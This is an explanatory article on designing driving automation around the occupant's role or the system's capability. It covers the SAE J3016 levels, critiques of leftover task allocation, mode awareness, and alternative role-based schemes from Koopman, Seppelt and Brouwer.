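# Designing driving automation around the occupant's role or the system's capability, and the problem of mode awareness

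## The driving task, the SAE levels and the roles of the person in the driver's seat

In driving automation, hardware and software do part or all of the work of driving continuously, rather than for a moment in an emergency. Driving automation systems range from simple ones that keep a set distance from the car in front to ones that can carry passengers through a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Many cars on sale combine several automation functions, each of which leaves the person in the driver's seat with a different job. For example, she may have to watch the road throughout when using one function but be allowed to look away until an alert sounds when using another.

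The usual way of sorting these functions comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued J3016 in 2014. The document's six "SAE levels" now appear in laws, advertising and newspapers.

### The driving task and the six levels

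J3016 rests on the notion of a dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International divides it into six parts:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
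- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures

Choosing a destination, or deciding when to leave, falls outside the task.

A system counts as driving automation only if it performs its share of the driving task on a sustained basis, both during and between events on the road. Automatic emergency braking does not count, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Conventional cruise control does not count either, because it holds its speed whatever the car ahead does. Adaptive cruise control qualifies because it slows down for the car ahead.

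Every system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and the visibility of lane markings. When a system fails or is about to leave its domain, a person or the system must continue driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop, which SAE International calls the fallback. The driving task, the domain and the fallback together determine the system's level.

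| Level | SAE name (2021) | Steers | Controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person or system | System or person | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | System | Person | Person | Limited |
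| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | System | Person, after an alert or an evident fault | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 1, the system controls either steering or speed, but not both at once. Systems at Levels 1 and 2 respond to some events, such as a slowing car ahead, but miss others, so the person has to watch the road too.

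A level applies to a function while it is running, not to the car, so one car can operate at Levels 0, 2 and 3 within an hour. A higher level does not mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International points out that a Level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended the function to do, and no set of tests can establish it from outside.

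### The roles that J3016 defines

The 2021 edition names five kinds of user: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, driverless operation dispatcher and remote assistant. The dispatcher sends a driverless vehicle out on a trip, and the remote assistant advises the vehicle from a distance without driving it. Someone sitting in the car can have one of the other three roles. At Levels 0 to 2, the person in the driver's seat is the driver. At Level 3, she is the fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must take over when the system signals her to. At Levels 4 and 5, she is a passenger.

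SAE International does not list "supervisor" as a separate role in J3016. It treats supervising as something a driver does while a Level 1 or Level 2 function is on, so a person who steers through every bend and a person who only watches the wheel turn have the same role. Many researchers separate them, and use "supervisor" for somebody who watches the system continuously and must intervene without being asked. J3016 also omits "collaborator", a term for a person who performs the driving task together with the system, both contributing at the same time.

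J3016 also defines a role by what the person is expected to do, not by what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and a fallback-ready user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user.

SAE International revised its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* in September 2026. The new version has 52 pages, up from 41, according to the catalogue of Nimonik, a standards retailer. It keeps the six levels but changes their short descriptions. Level 2, previously labelled "partial driving automation", is now described as help with both steering and speed for a driver who must supervise constantly and intervene when necessary. The new wording includes the person's role in the label, though SAE International warns that the labels are not the definitions.

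The revision probably kept the roles inside the car. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that covers United Nations rules adopted in June 2026, attributes the same five user roles to J3016, with "ADS assistant" in place of "remote assistant". ADS, short for automated driving system, is SAE's term for a system at Levels 3 to 5. The glossary also shows how far legal terms differ from SAE's. British law has a "user-in-charge", the United Nations rules have a "fallback user", and Germany keeps its ordinary word for the driver, *Fahrzeugführer*. ISO's counterpart to J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is still in its first edition, but DIN, the German standards body, lists a successor in preparation in its *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

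### One commute, three modes

Suppose a commuter's car has a Level 2 function for motorways and a Level 3 function for traffic jams on the same motorways.

She drives the car herself from home to the slip road. She steers, controls the speed, watches the traffic and decides when to change lane. If a child runs out and automatic emergency braking activates before she reacts, she is still the driver and still performs the entire driving task.

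On the motorway she switches on the Level 2 function, and the car keeps its lane and its distance. She may take her feet off the pedals and, in some cars, her hands off the wheel. *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*, on the Greek motoring site Autotypos, gives Ford's BlueCruise as an example of hands-off driving. The driver must still watch the road. If the car fails to keep its distance in a curve, she has to notice and brake, even if no alert comes first. The wording in SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart for consumers, is "You are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and without steering.

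Traffic slows to a crawl, which meets the conditions for the Level 3 function, and she switches it on. Little visibly changes, since the car was already steering and braking, but her job changes a great deal because the system now watches the road as well. She may look away from it and, where the law allows, read her messages. She must stay in the seat, awake and able to drive. She must also react to an obvious mechanical fault, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, whether or not an alert sounds. SAE calls this condition receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having listened for it.

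After twenty minutes the jam clears. The car is about to leave the domain of its Level 3 function, so the system issues a take-over request, the signal that the commuter must resume driving (called a "request to intervene" in J3016). The system keeps driving for at least several seconds, according to SAE International. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, estimates that a driver needs at least six seconds and probably much longer, in a Reuters analysis relayed by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels a little over 100 metres in six seconds. The commuter looks up, takes the wheel and drives the rest of the way.

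If she had not responded, the car might have performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, the simplest of which is a controlled stop in its own lane. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over where there is a free hard shoulder, but the definition of Level 3 does not guarantee that the system can reach safety unaided, whereas the definition of Level 4 does. With a Level 4 motorway function, she would have been a passenger, free to sleep, and could have safely ignored the alert at the end of the jam.

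A mode is a state of the vehicle with its own division of the driving task. On this trip, the car went from manual to Level 2, then to Level 3 and back to manual. (The first edition of J3016 used "driving mode" for the operational design domain, but SAE International has since abandoned that usage.) A role is the task and responsibility that a person has in a given mode, so the commuter was in turn driver, supervisor, fallback-ready user and driver again. A handover is any transfer of the driving task between person and system. The trip included three handovers, and the last was a take-over, which is a transfer to the person. Throughout, the commuter needed mode awareness, which means knowing which mode was active, what it could do and what she had to do.

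### What is on the road in late 2026

The first half of this commute is common. In China, Level 2 systems have reached 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles, according to July 2026 industry ministry data cited in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. TecnoAndroid's *Guida autonoma, la Cina vieta i nomi ingannevoli dal 2027* specifies that a figure of this size refers to new cars sold, not to all cars in use.

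Level 3 systems are rare, and they have become rarer in the United States. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026) reports that Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021. Mercedes-Benz followed, and in 2023 its Drive Pilot became the first Level 3 system approved for use in the United States, on the S-Class and EQS. It worked only up to about 40 miles an hour, on certain roads and in good weather. Mercedes-Benz has now suspended it for new models because of weak demand, according to Ta Nea, which cites the Reuters analysis. The company's chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, told Motor1 that it is turning towards more capable Level 2 systems and plans Level 4 in production cars only after 2030, according to UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems*. If that plan holds, the suspension may be more than a pause. BMW has also suspended its Level 3 development,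 according to Newmoney's *Η κούρσα για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση στρέφεται στα συστήματα Επιπέδου 2*.

Ford and General Motors, by contrast, plan to introduce "eyes-off" systems. Ta Nea reports that at the CES trade show in January, Ford announced one for 2028, as an optional extra on a new line of cheaper electric vehicles. General Motors has announced one for the Cadillac Escalade IQ by 2028, to cover 600,000 miles of mapped highways. Others in the industry doubt the economics. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that developing a Level 3 system costs up to 1.5 billion dollars, nearly twice as much as a Level 2 system. Liability also shifts from the driver to the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is driving.

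China has approved its first Level 3 cars for public roads, from Changan and BAIC. According to Newmoney, they run under special conditional permits, so the approval is narrower than one for general sale. A mandatory Chinese safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027.

### Studying cars that do not exist yet

Few Level 3 cars are available, so researchers who want to know how people behave in one often have to simulate it. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human driver, called the "wizard", plays the part of the automation. The participant sits in what looks like the driver's seat of an automated car, while the wizard drives with a second set of controls, perhaps behind a partition. Displays and sounds imitate a mode being switched on or a take-over request.

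The method lets researchers test a role before engineers can build the system that would create it. Compared with a driving simulator, it offers real traffic, real motion and some sense of risk, and the researchers can still decide when a take-over request comes. But human wizards drive differently from one session to the next and do not make the mistakes that software makes. Participants who see through the deception are also no longer reacting to automation.

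### Two starting points for design

In capability-based design, engineers establish what sensors and software can do reliably, and in which conditions, then automate that and leave the rest to the person. In the commuter's car, they could reliably automate steering and speed control on any motorway, which gave her a Level 2 mode, and the whole driving task in slow traffic, which gave her a Level 3 mode. These capabilities determined her roles. As the technology improves, the system takes over more of the driving task from her. The SAE levels closely fit this approach because they classify functions by how much of the task the system performs, and J3016 gives the driver at Levels 1 and 2 "the remainder". However, SAE International presents the levels as a description and does not prescribe this approach or impose any design requirements.

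In role-based design, the designers first choose a coherent task for the person in the driver's seat, whether to drive, supervise, collaborate with the system or simply ride. Then they shape the automation, modes and displays to fit that task. For the commuter's car, they would first ask which jobs she should have on her way to work and how she will tell them apart. They might then leave out a mode that the engineers could build, restrict a function to roads where her role stays the same for long stretches, or require her to keep her hands on the wheel even where the software could manage without them. Her car could still have the same sensors and software as one designed around the system's capability.

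## What a division of tasks by capability leaves to the driver

When engineers automate everything they can and leave the rest to the driver, nobody has designed the driver's task. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this leftover allocation. The commuter's job in her Level 2 mode was allocated this way, and the method gives engineers no reason to check whether a person can do it well.

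### From Fitts's list to the leftovers

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better. In *Automation as alien*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan considers the list well out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people at many of the things Fitts thought people did better. But De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for dividing tasks between people and machines.

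Fitts's list has a column for people's strengths, so designers can use it to give people tasks they are good at. Under leftover allocation, a person gets a task because no machine can do it yet, but that is no evidence that a person can. Monitoring is one of the most common leftover tasks, and Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, trace the warning that people cannot keep it up for long periods to Fitts's 1951 report.

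Lisanne Bainbridge discussed the problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where automatic control runs the process and a human operator takes over when conditions become abnormal. The operator gets little practice at controlling the process but has to control it when doing so is hardest. The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car is in much the same position.

### The case against the levels, premise by premise

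Canellas and Haga, who had studied automation in aviation and military operations, wrote after six fatal crashes of automated vehicles, including the one that killed the Tesla driver Walter Huang in 2018. Their target is the SAE levels, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has adopted as its own categories. Their argument has five premises:

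1. The levels classify vehicles by what the automation can do. Their names, from "no driving automation" to "full driving automation", describe the machine and leave out how machine and driver work together.
2. At Level 2, this makes the driver's task a remainder. J3016 gives the driver whatever part of the driving task the system does not perform, along with the duty to supervise and intervene.
3. The remainder is a bad job. It consists largely of monitoring, with long stretches of very little work and sudden peaks. Drivers lose track of the situation, stop checking what the system does and in time lose their skill.
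4. The Level 2 driver must also judge when the system is suitable and take back the entire task at once when it is not. Many parts of the work depend on each other in ways she cannot see, and the levels include no account of how the car should help her.
5. A designer may be liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic relationship between accidents of that kind and a precaution that the designer did not take. Nearly 70 years of research had established such a relationship.

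Canellas and Haga conclude that crashes like Huang's were foreseeable and that the drivers were not solely to blame. They want NHTSA to stop allowing manufacturers to automate everything they can while leaving the rest to the human.

The article is an opinion piece with no new data, and some of its premises are stronger than others. The complaint about names is the weakest, because SAE International defines each level by the roles of both person and system, even if the short label doesn't show this. The claim that the Level 2 driver gets a remainder is clearly right, since J3016 itself uses that word. But a remainder can still be a sensible job. A driver using adaptive cruise control also does what the system does not, and her tasks form a coherent whole because she is still steering. The trouble at Level 2 is that the remainder is mainly monitoring, so the argument depends heavily on the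 claim that people monitor badly. Canellas and Haga support that claim with research that began in aviation, but later experiments in cars are a better test of it.

Tesla responded to one of the crashes by saying that attentive drivers who use its Autopilot are safer than drivers without it. Canellas and Haga do not compare crash rates, so they cannot refute that claim. Their legal premise does not strictly require them to, because an accident can be foreseeable even if the system prevents more accidents than it causes.

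### The tasks that automation adds

Subtraction gives only part of the driver's new job, because automation also creates work. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, a white paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, identify three supervision tasks that nobody has in an ordinary car:

- monitoring how the automation performs
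- responding to its messages, chiefly requests to take back control
- deciding when to use it, given its operational design domain

They set these beside five tasks of controlling the vehicle: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, monitoring the vehicle, and responding in an emergency. A driver at Level 0 has all five. At Level 2 she gives up steering and speed control but gains all three supervision tasks, for a total of six. At Level 3 she has three tasks: responding in an emergency, answering the system's messages, and deciding when to use it. At Level 4 she only decides when to use the system, and at Level 5 she has no tasks. These counts don't measure effort, since steering is continuous and a message may come once an hour. But they show that a driver can hand over the most visible part of driving and end up with more tasks.

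The commuter has to learn when her car's lane-keeping is unreliable on the motorway, perhaps on worn markings or in low sun. She has to read the display, notice if the car drifts towards the next lane and decide whether to leave the function on when it starts to rain. Seppelt and colleagues list the skills this takes: interpreting what the car displays, knowing how each function behaves in each situation, judging whether to let it continue, resisting boredom and keeping up one's own driving skills. Keeping up her driving skills is difficult because she practises less the more she uses the function.

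Seppelt and colleagues go too far when they fault the SAE division of tasks for ignoring this added work. J3016's description of the Level 2 driver's role, which Canellas and Haga quote, includes supervising the system, intervening, and deciding when to switch it on and off. It does not include an estimate of how hard these duties are.

The decision about when to use a function also differs between levels. SAE International explains in the 2021 edition that Level 3 and Level 4 functions are, by definition, designed to enforce the limits of their domain and prevent anyone from switching them on outside it. Level 1 and Level 2 functions need not do so. The driver therefore has to know more about the limits of these lower-level functions, even though they can do less.

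### Why watching the road is hard to separate from controlling the car

Seppelt and colleagues argue that the system's tasks at Level 2, steering and speed control, are not cleanly separable from the driver's task of detecting and responding to events on the road.

Part of their argument is about definitions. Responding to an event on the road means steering or braking. If the commuter swerves around a fallen ladder, she performs the response that J3016 assigns to her by steering, which it assigns to the system. The system also does part of the driver's task, because it must detect the car ahead before it can slow for it. SAE International concedes much of this, since it accepts that Level 2 systems respond to some events themselves. The objection therefore applies more to the tables that assign each task to one party than to the full definitions.

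The other, more important part is attention. In manual driving, a person looks at the road because she needs to know where to steer next, and each correction gives her feedback on what the car is doing. Without steering and its feedback, she has to make a separate effort to watch the road. Seppelt and colleagues conclude that drivers who do not control the car cannot be expected to scan the road as often and as widely as drivers who do. They may then miss a silent failure, in which the system can no longer handle the situation but issues no alert.

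Seppelt and colleagues extend the point to Level 3, where they disagree with SAE International. SAE compares an alert to a fire alarm, which a person can notice without listening for it. Seppelt and colleagues treat readiness to respond as a form of monitoring, tied to control of the car. Both can be right about different moments. The commuter will probably hear the alert, but she then has to work out where the surrounding cars are and how fast they are moving, and the alert doesn't include that information.

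The claim that the tasks "cannot be separated" is still too strong, because driving instructors watch the road while somebody else steers, and they intervene in time. But instructors are trained for this, and their pupils make mistakes often enough to keep them alert, whereas a good Level 2 system may go for weeks without a serious mistake. Seppelt and colleagues' claim that separation reduces engagement and slows the driver's response is better supported, though the evidence comes from other researchers' studies. Their own survey was about how consumers understand names for types of automation.

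They suggest two remedies within a Level 2 or Level 3 car. The driver can keep steering together with the system, or a display can continuously give her the feedback she would otherwise get from controlling the car. Both depart from leftover allocation because they give the driver something to do or perceive even though the system could manage without it.

### Counting what each level demands

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, tried to quantify how much each level of automation requires of a driver. They sorted driving into three kinds of behaviour that Jens Rasmussen had distinguished in 1983. Skill-based behaviour, such as a practised driver's steering, needs no conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour, such as giving way at a junction, follows a stored procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning through an unfamiliar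 situation, such as a first skid.

Their baseline is a European driver who has just passed the test. They took 128 skills from a list for driving examiners, 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and 65 knowledge-based behaviours from advanced driving courses. For each SAE level, they estimated how many of these the person still needs and how many new ones the automation adds.

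| Behaviours required | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43–114 | 0–40 | 0–39 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–250 | 29–51 | 0–29 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 34–81 | 0 or unknown | 0 or unknown |

At Level 2, the driver sheds 14 skill-based and 4 rule-based behaviours and takes on 16 knowledge-based ones, so the total falls only from 447 to 445. That total means little, because checking a tyre and handling a skid each count as one behaviour, and Heikoop and colleagues point out that some behaviours matter more than others. The change in the kind of work is more informative. The system takes over routine work, and the driver gets more of the work that needs thought, such as understanding who is doing what and when it is safe to attend to something else.

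The wide range at Level 3 comes from the operational design domain. An earlier version of the 2019 paper, *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Heikoop and Hagenzieker, 2018), predicted a "massive drop" in the skills required. The later paper adds that a function for traffic jams might leave the driver needing every skill she needs at Level 2. This correction is important because Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was a function of that narrow kind.

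Heikoop and colleagues compare these demands with what people can do, but this part of the framework has less support because they did not measure any drivers. They cite Bainbridge and later writers for the claim that unused skills decay, so that a driver has to think through what she once did automatically. Under J3016, the person is still the fallback up to Level 3, as though she had been driving manually all along. Heikoop and colleagues call this expectation "misplaced". Their reasoning is persuasive for someone who does most of her driving in a Level 3 mode, but weaker for a commuter who still drives herself to the motorway every morning.

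Heikoop and colleagues also object to the order in which automation takes over tasks. Early systems help with things most people do well, such as keeping their distance from other vehicles, and leave the harder tasks to the driver. Heikoop and colleagues would start with tasks people do badly, such as parallel parking and reversing. They worry that tasks difficult for drivers are also difficult to program, but their inventory of systems on the market includes automated parking, so at least some of these tasks can be automated.

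The framework remains untested, and its figures for Levels 4 and 5 are largely guesses. Heikoop and colleagues still conclude from it that, morally, somebody should understand what the system can really do and accept responsibility for its behaviour, and that the driver becomes a poor candidate as automation increases. They propose the designers instead, or possibly operators in a control room.

### The defence of J3016

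SAE International can answer much of this criticism. J3016 is descriptive, and its levels record what the manufacturer intends. They don't predict how well the person or the machine will perform. The first purpose J3016 lists is clarifying the driver's role. It can't show whether people are able to supervise a Level 2 system, because that requires experiments and J3016 is a classification.

Sheridan and William Verplank devised the original levels of automation in 1978, for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In a 2018 comment that Canellas and Haga quote, Sheridan wrote that such levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He doubts that a science of dividing tasks is achievable. Design will remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error", he wrote in a passage that appears in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation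 framework in automated vehicles*.

However, Sheridan still finds fault with the SAE levels. In the same comment, according to Canellas and Haga, he named NHTSA's categories as an example of levels that do not suit their context. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) go further in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*. They derived an optimal design for the take-over request at Level 3 and found that a system with such a request should no longer be called simply "conditional driving automation". In their view, the definition of Level 3 is incomplete and the list lacks at least one level. If they are right, the taxonomy itself has a fault that a disclaimer does not remove, because an engineer who followed the definition faithfully would miss the better design.

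Another of J3016's stated purposes further weakens the disclaimer. The document is meant to provide "a useful framework for driving automation specifications and technical requirements". SAE International therefore declines to write a specification but invites others to base theirs on its categories, and it should expect them to do so.

### Do the levels steer design?

Leftover allocation is older than J3016, so the levels cannot have caused it. Canellas and Haga themselves cite a 1989 task force of the American airline industry, which reported that designers in the 1970s and early 1980s had thought it appropriate to automate as much as possible. SAE International also made consistency with current industry practice a principle, and it largely adopted levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published in 2013. J3016 probably described an approach that engineers already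 followed.

A classification can still entrench a habit. Drawing on their work with developers, Stayton and Stilgoe argue in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2020) that the levels now serve developers far more than the public. They write that the levels contribute to a story in which self-driving is a race towards more autonomy, and that they make "a poor roadmap" because they do not show whether the destination is desirable. SAE International's statement that the numbers imply no ranking is unlikely to stop people from reading Level 4 as better than Level 2. Stayton and Stilgoe's evidence is about how developers talk and think, and only indirectly about what they build.

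Regulation is a more concrete way the levels could influence design. NHTSA's own 2013 levels focused on the role of the human operator, according to the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article, but the agency later adopted SAE's. Canellas and Haga report that by 2020, Level 2 was the highest level many American states allowed without formal regulation. Because manufacturers assign the levels themselves, such a rule plausibly gives them a reason to keep the driver legally responsible for watching the road, even when the car does nearly everything else. Canellas and Haga do not trace the design of any particular car to this incentive.

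A test vehicle's automation level can differ greatly from the work its driver actually does. Stayton and Stilgoe argue that a vehicle which needs a backup driver is at Level 3 at most, whatever its developers are aiming for. SAE International takes the opposite view in the 2021 edition, where a function intended for Level 4 keeps that label while a test driver supervises it. The test driver may therefore have to watch the road all day, even though the vehicle's level suggests that the person inside is only a passenger.

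Human-factors researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation help designers. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that models based on levels have been of little use in predicting how people perform. Wickens is more hopeful in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying or elaborating the models can meet some of the concerns that the researcher David Kaber raised about their usefulness in design. Neither work settles the matter for cars, because both deal with models meant to predict human performance, which J3016 is not meant to do. But if Jamieson and Skraaning are right that even models built to predict performance are of little use for it, manufacturers have even less reason to expect guidance on the driver's task from the SAE levels.

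Most of the fault, then, lies with manufacturers who give drivers a task that nobody has checked they can do, and with regulators who accept the level as a sufficient description of that task. J3016 leaves open whether a Level 2 car requires the driver's hands on the wheel, whether it works on every road or only on motorways, and whether the manufacturer has tested that people can supervise it. In 2018 NHTSA published human-factors guidance for designing Level 2 and Level 3 systems around drivers' limitations, so a designer can use the SAE levels and still start from what drivers can do.

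## Schemes that start from the person's role

Several researchers have sorted driving automation by what it requires of the person, to replace or supplement the SAE levels. Lawmakers have also had to define roles, because a court needs to know who was driving. The schemes range from two categories to eighteen. They classify the commuter's Level 2 mode in largely the same way, but differ on her Level 3 mode.

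### Driving or riding

The simplest scheme is in the AgeLab white paper, where Seppelt and colleagues propose that consumers need only the words "driving" and "riding". A person is driving if the vehicle's designers expect a driver in the driver's seat, and riding if they intend the vehicle to operate with no driver present. Cruise control and hands-free lane-keeping both count as driving, however much of the work the car does.

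Seppelt and colleagues also word the test in other ways. In one version, it depends on whether the person has to stay engaged in some aspect of driving, and in another, on whether the person or the automation is responsible for safety. All versions give the same answer for most functions, but not for Level 3. The commuter in the traffic jam has to stay in the driver's seat, so she is driving, but the system is controlling the car and watching the road, so she is arguably riding. Their longer list of six automation types for consumers doesn't resolve this, because in place of SAE Level 3 it has a "self-driving test vehicle" supervised by a professional, and it has no type for an ordinary owner who waits for a take-over request.

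A manufacturer that designed by this scheme would have to remove the ambiguity from the car itself, either by keeping the commuter engaged throughout the jam or by making the car able to reach safety without her. Seppelt and colleagues offer the two words mainly as a way to explain the technology to the public, rather than as a design requirement. A drawback of the scheme's simplicity is that "driving", like J3016's "driver", does not distinguish steering from supervising.

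### What the AgeLab survey found

Seppelt and colleagues ran an online survey from 6 to 31 July 2018 to test whether their six types were easier to understand than SAE's six levels. They recruited through the websites of AgeLab and the New England University Transportation Center. Of the 292 people who completed the survey, 181 saw the new terms and definitions and 111 saw SAE's. All owned a vehicle, drove at least once a week and had at least five years' driving experience. Their average age was a little over 60.

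Each respondent read a definition of every type, in random order, and ticked the tasks she would perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. She scored a point for each of the five options that she correctly ticked or left blank. Seppelt and colleagues tested three sets of new terms on different people, then compared the most accurately understood term for each type with its SAE counterpart.

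| New term | Mean score out of 5 | SAE term | Significantly higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention technology | 3.05 | No driving automation | SAE term |
| Assisted driving | 3.52 | Driver assistance | New term |
| Supervised driving | 2.60–2.65 | Partial driving automation | Neither |
| Self-driving test vehicle | 2.45–2.53 | Conditional driving automation | New term |
| Conditional self-driving | 1.62 | High driving automation | SAE term |
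| Driverless | 3.06 | Full driving automation | Neither |

The new terms had mixed results, doing better on two types, worse on two and the same on two. Their results were slightly stronger when respondents rated how well each term fitted its definition, with the new terms doing better on the same two types and significantly worse on none. The better result for "self-driving test vehicle" is little evidence about Level 3, because a test vehicle with a professional on board differs from a Level 3 car.

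Average accuracy across the six types was 2.77, which Seppelt and colleagues call low to moderate. That may be too favorable, since tossing a coin for each option would average 2.5. Respondents did best near the ends of the scale, where "assisted driving", "driverless" and SAE's "no driving automation" all scored above 3.

The result for "supervised driving" is the most relevant to role-based design because, unlike "partial driving automation", the term names the person's job. It made no significant difference, but its definition was confusing. The definition described technology that was "monitoring all road and vehicle conditions" yet still required human supervision, while the scoring key assigned two of the four tasks to the person. A respondent who took the definition literally could easily have lost points.

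Respondents scored well below chance on "conditional self-driving", so they were not simply guessing. The definition implies that the right answer was "none of these". If so, they must have ticked more than two of the four tasks on average, and assigning themselves too many tasks is a safer mistake than assigning too few. Some may have been thinking of the whole trip, since the definition limited self-driving to certain conditions, such as driving on a highway.

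Seppelt and colleagues take the better scores at the extremes as a reason to consider two categories instead of six, but they did not test "driving" and "riding" with participants. People can probably tell cruise control from a driverless taxi under any scheme, so two categories help only if people also put Level 2 and Level 3 in the correct category.

### Koopman's five modes

*A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) sorts a vehicle's operation into modes by who drives, who is responsible for driving safely, and who is responsible for all other safety tasks, such as buckling children in, securing the load and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, intended the modes for consumers and legislators and was content for engineers to keep using the SAE levels.

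| Mode | Person's role | Drives | Responsible for driving safety | Responsible for other safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Driving | Person | Person | Person |
| Supervised | Eyes on the road | Vehicle | Person | Person |
| Automated | Eyes off the road | Vehicle | Vehicle | Person |
| Autonomous | No human driver | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Road testing | Trained safety driver | Vehicle | Person | Person |

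Supervised and road testing have the same answers to all three questions, but road testing needs a specially trained driver because the technology is immature. Koopman uses this difference to limit what manufacturers should give the public. In his view, an untrained driver can reasonably supervise a system that keeps its lane and its distance on a highway. If the vehicle can also turn at intersections, he argues, an ordinary driver cannot safely supervise it, and it is probably a test vehicle. An engineer following leftover allocation would add turning as soon as the software could do it most of the time. Under Koopman's scheme, adding it could make the car unsuitable for sale as a supervised vehicle.

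The other modes also come with requirements for the car. A supervised mode must have an effective driver-monitoring system. An automated mode must take safe action when it reaches the limits of its ability, even if the person does nothing. An autonomous mode must also cope with a flat tyre or a battery fire and call for help. A car can offer several modes, but Koopman wants it to be in exactly one at any time, and wants the driver to know which one it is and be able to do what it requires.

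Koopman puts Level 3 under "supervised". As he reads J3016, the Level 3 driver must monitor the vehicle and be ready to take over even without notice. This is stricter than SAE International's account, which requires the driver to be receptive but not to monitor. Koopman still has a point, because a Level 3 car may not stop safely if the driver fails to respond. He notes that some companies use "Level 3" for cars that stop safely by themselves if the driver misses a problem. He calls these "Level 3+", and they are much closer to his automated mode.

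### Six jobs around an automated vehicle

In a later essay, Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, describes six roles that people have around automated machines, each of which somebody can perform on site or remotely:

- An operator continuously controls at least one aspect of the machine, such as steering.
- A supervisor watches and must notice for herself when to intervene.
- A decider answers a specific question when the system asks, such as whether a traffic light is red.
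- A responder deals with an incident that the system cannot handle, such as a crash or a stuck vehicle.
- Someone on standby waits, alert enough to take up another role in time.
- A maintainer charges, cleans, checks and repairs the equipment.

The main test is who has to notice the problem. If the person does, she is supervising. If the system detects it and offers her a specific choice, she is deciding. If the system detects it but leaves her to work out what to do, she is responding to an incident. A driver who confirms a lane change that her car has proposed is therefore deciding at that moment, even if she is supervising the rest of the time.

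Koopman developed these roles mainly in response to a dispute about robotaxis. The companies say that the remote assistants who advise their vehicles are not responsible for safety. Koopman disagrees because a wrong answer from an assistant about a traffic light can cause a crash. He wants states and cities to remain free to regulate people in each role, whatever SAE level the company claims.

Standby is the most important design concern for a private car because a lone commuter may have to be operator, supervisor and responder on the same trip, and the car has to allow for that. A robotaxi company can instead keep a pool of people with different skills and send each problem to the right person.

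### Brouwer's four states

Rino Brouwer of the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management presented a more detailed scheme in 2022. It came out of discussions with Bobbie Seppelt and other members of a human-factors group that supports the United Nations' work on automated driving. Brouwer, in *Possible roles for humans driving in automated vehicles*, gives the person four possible states:

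- performing: she completes the task herself
- supervising: she monitors the automation, the surroundings and the vehicle's behaviour
- available: she is conscious and can be interrupted, and can then start supervising or performing
- not available: she cannot be called on, and may be asleep

To classify a function, a designer splits driving into manoeuvres and asks what the person does in each. On a motorway, the manoeuvres are keeping the lane and following other cars, changing lane, overtaking, merging, exiting, passing road works and responding to emergency vehicles. Brouwer also separates operational control, which takes place within milliseconds, from tactical decisions that take seconds, such as when to overtake. The person can therefore supervise the steering while still performing the overtaking.

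Combining the states produces 18 named roles, from "conventional driver" to "safety steward". Brouwer counts 15 roles that a user might have in one driving environment and suspects the reality is even more complicated.

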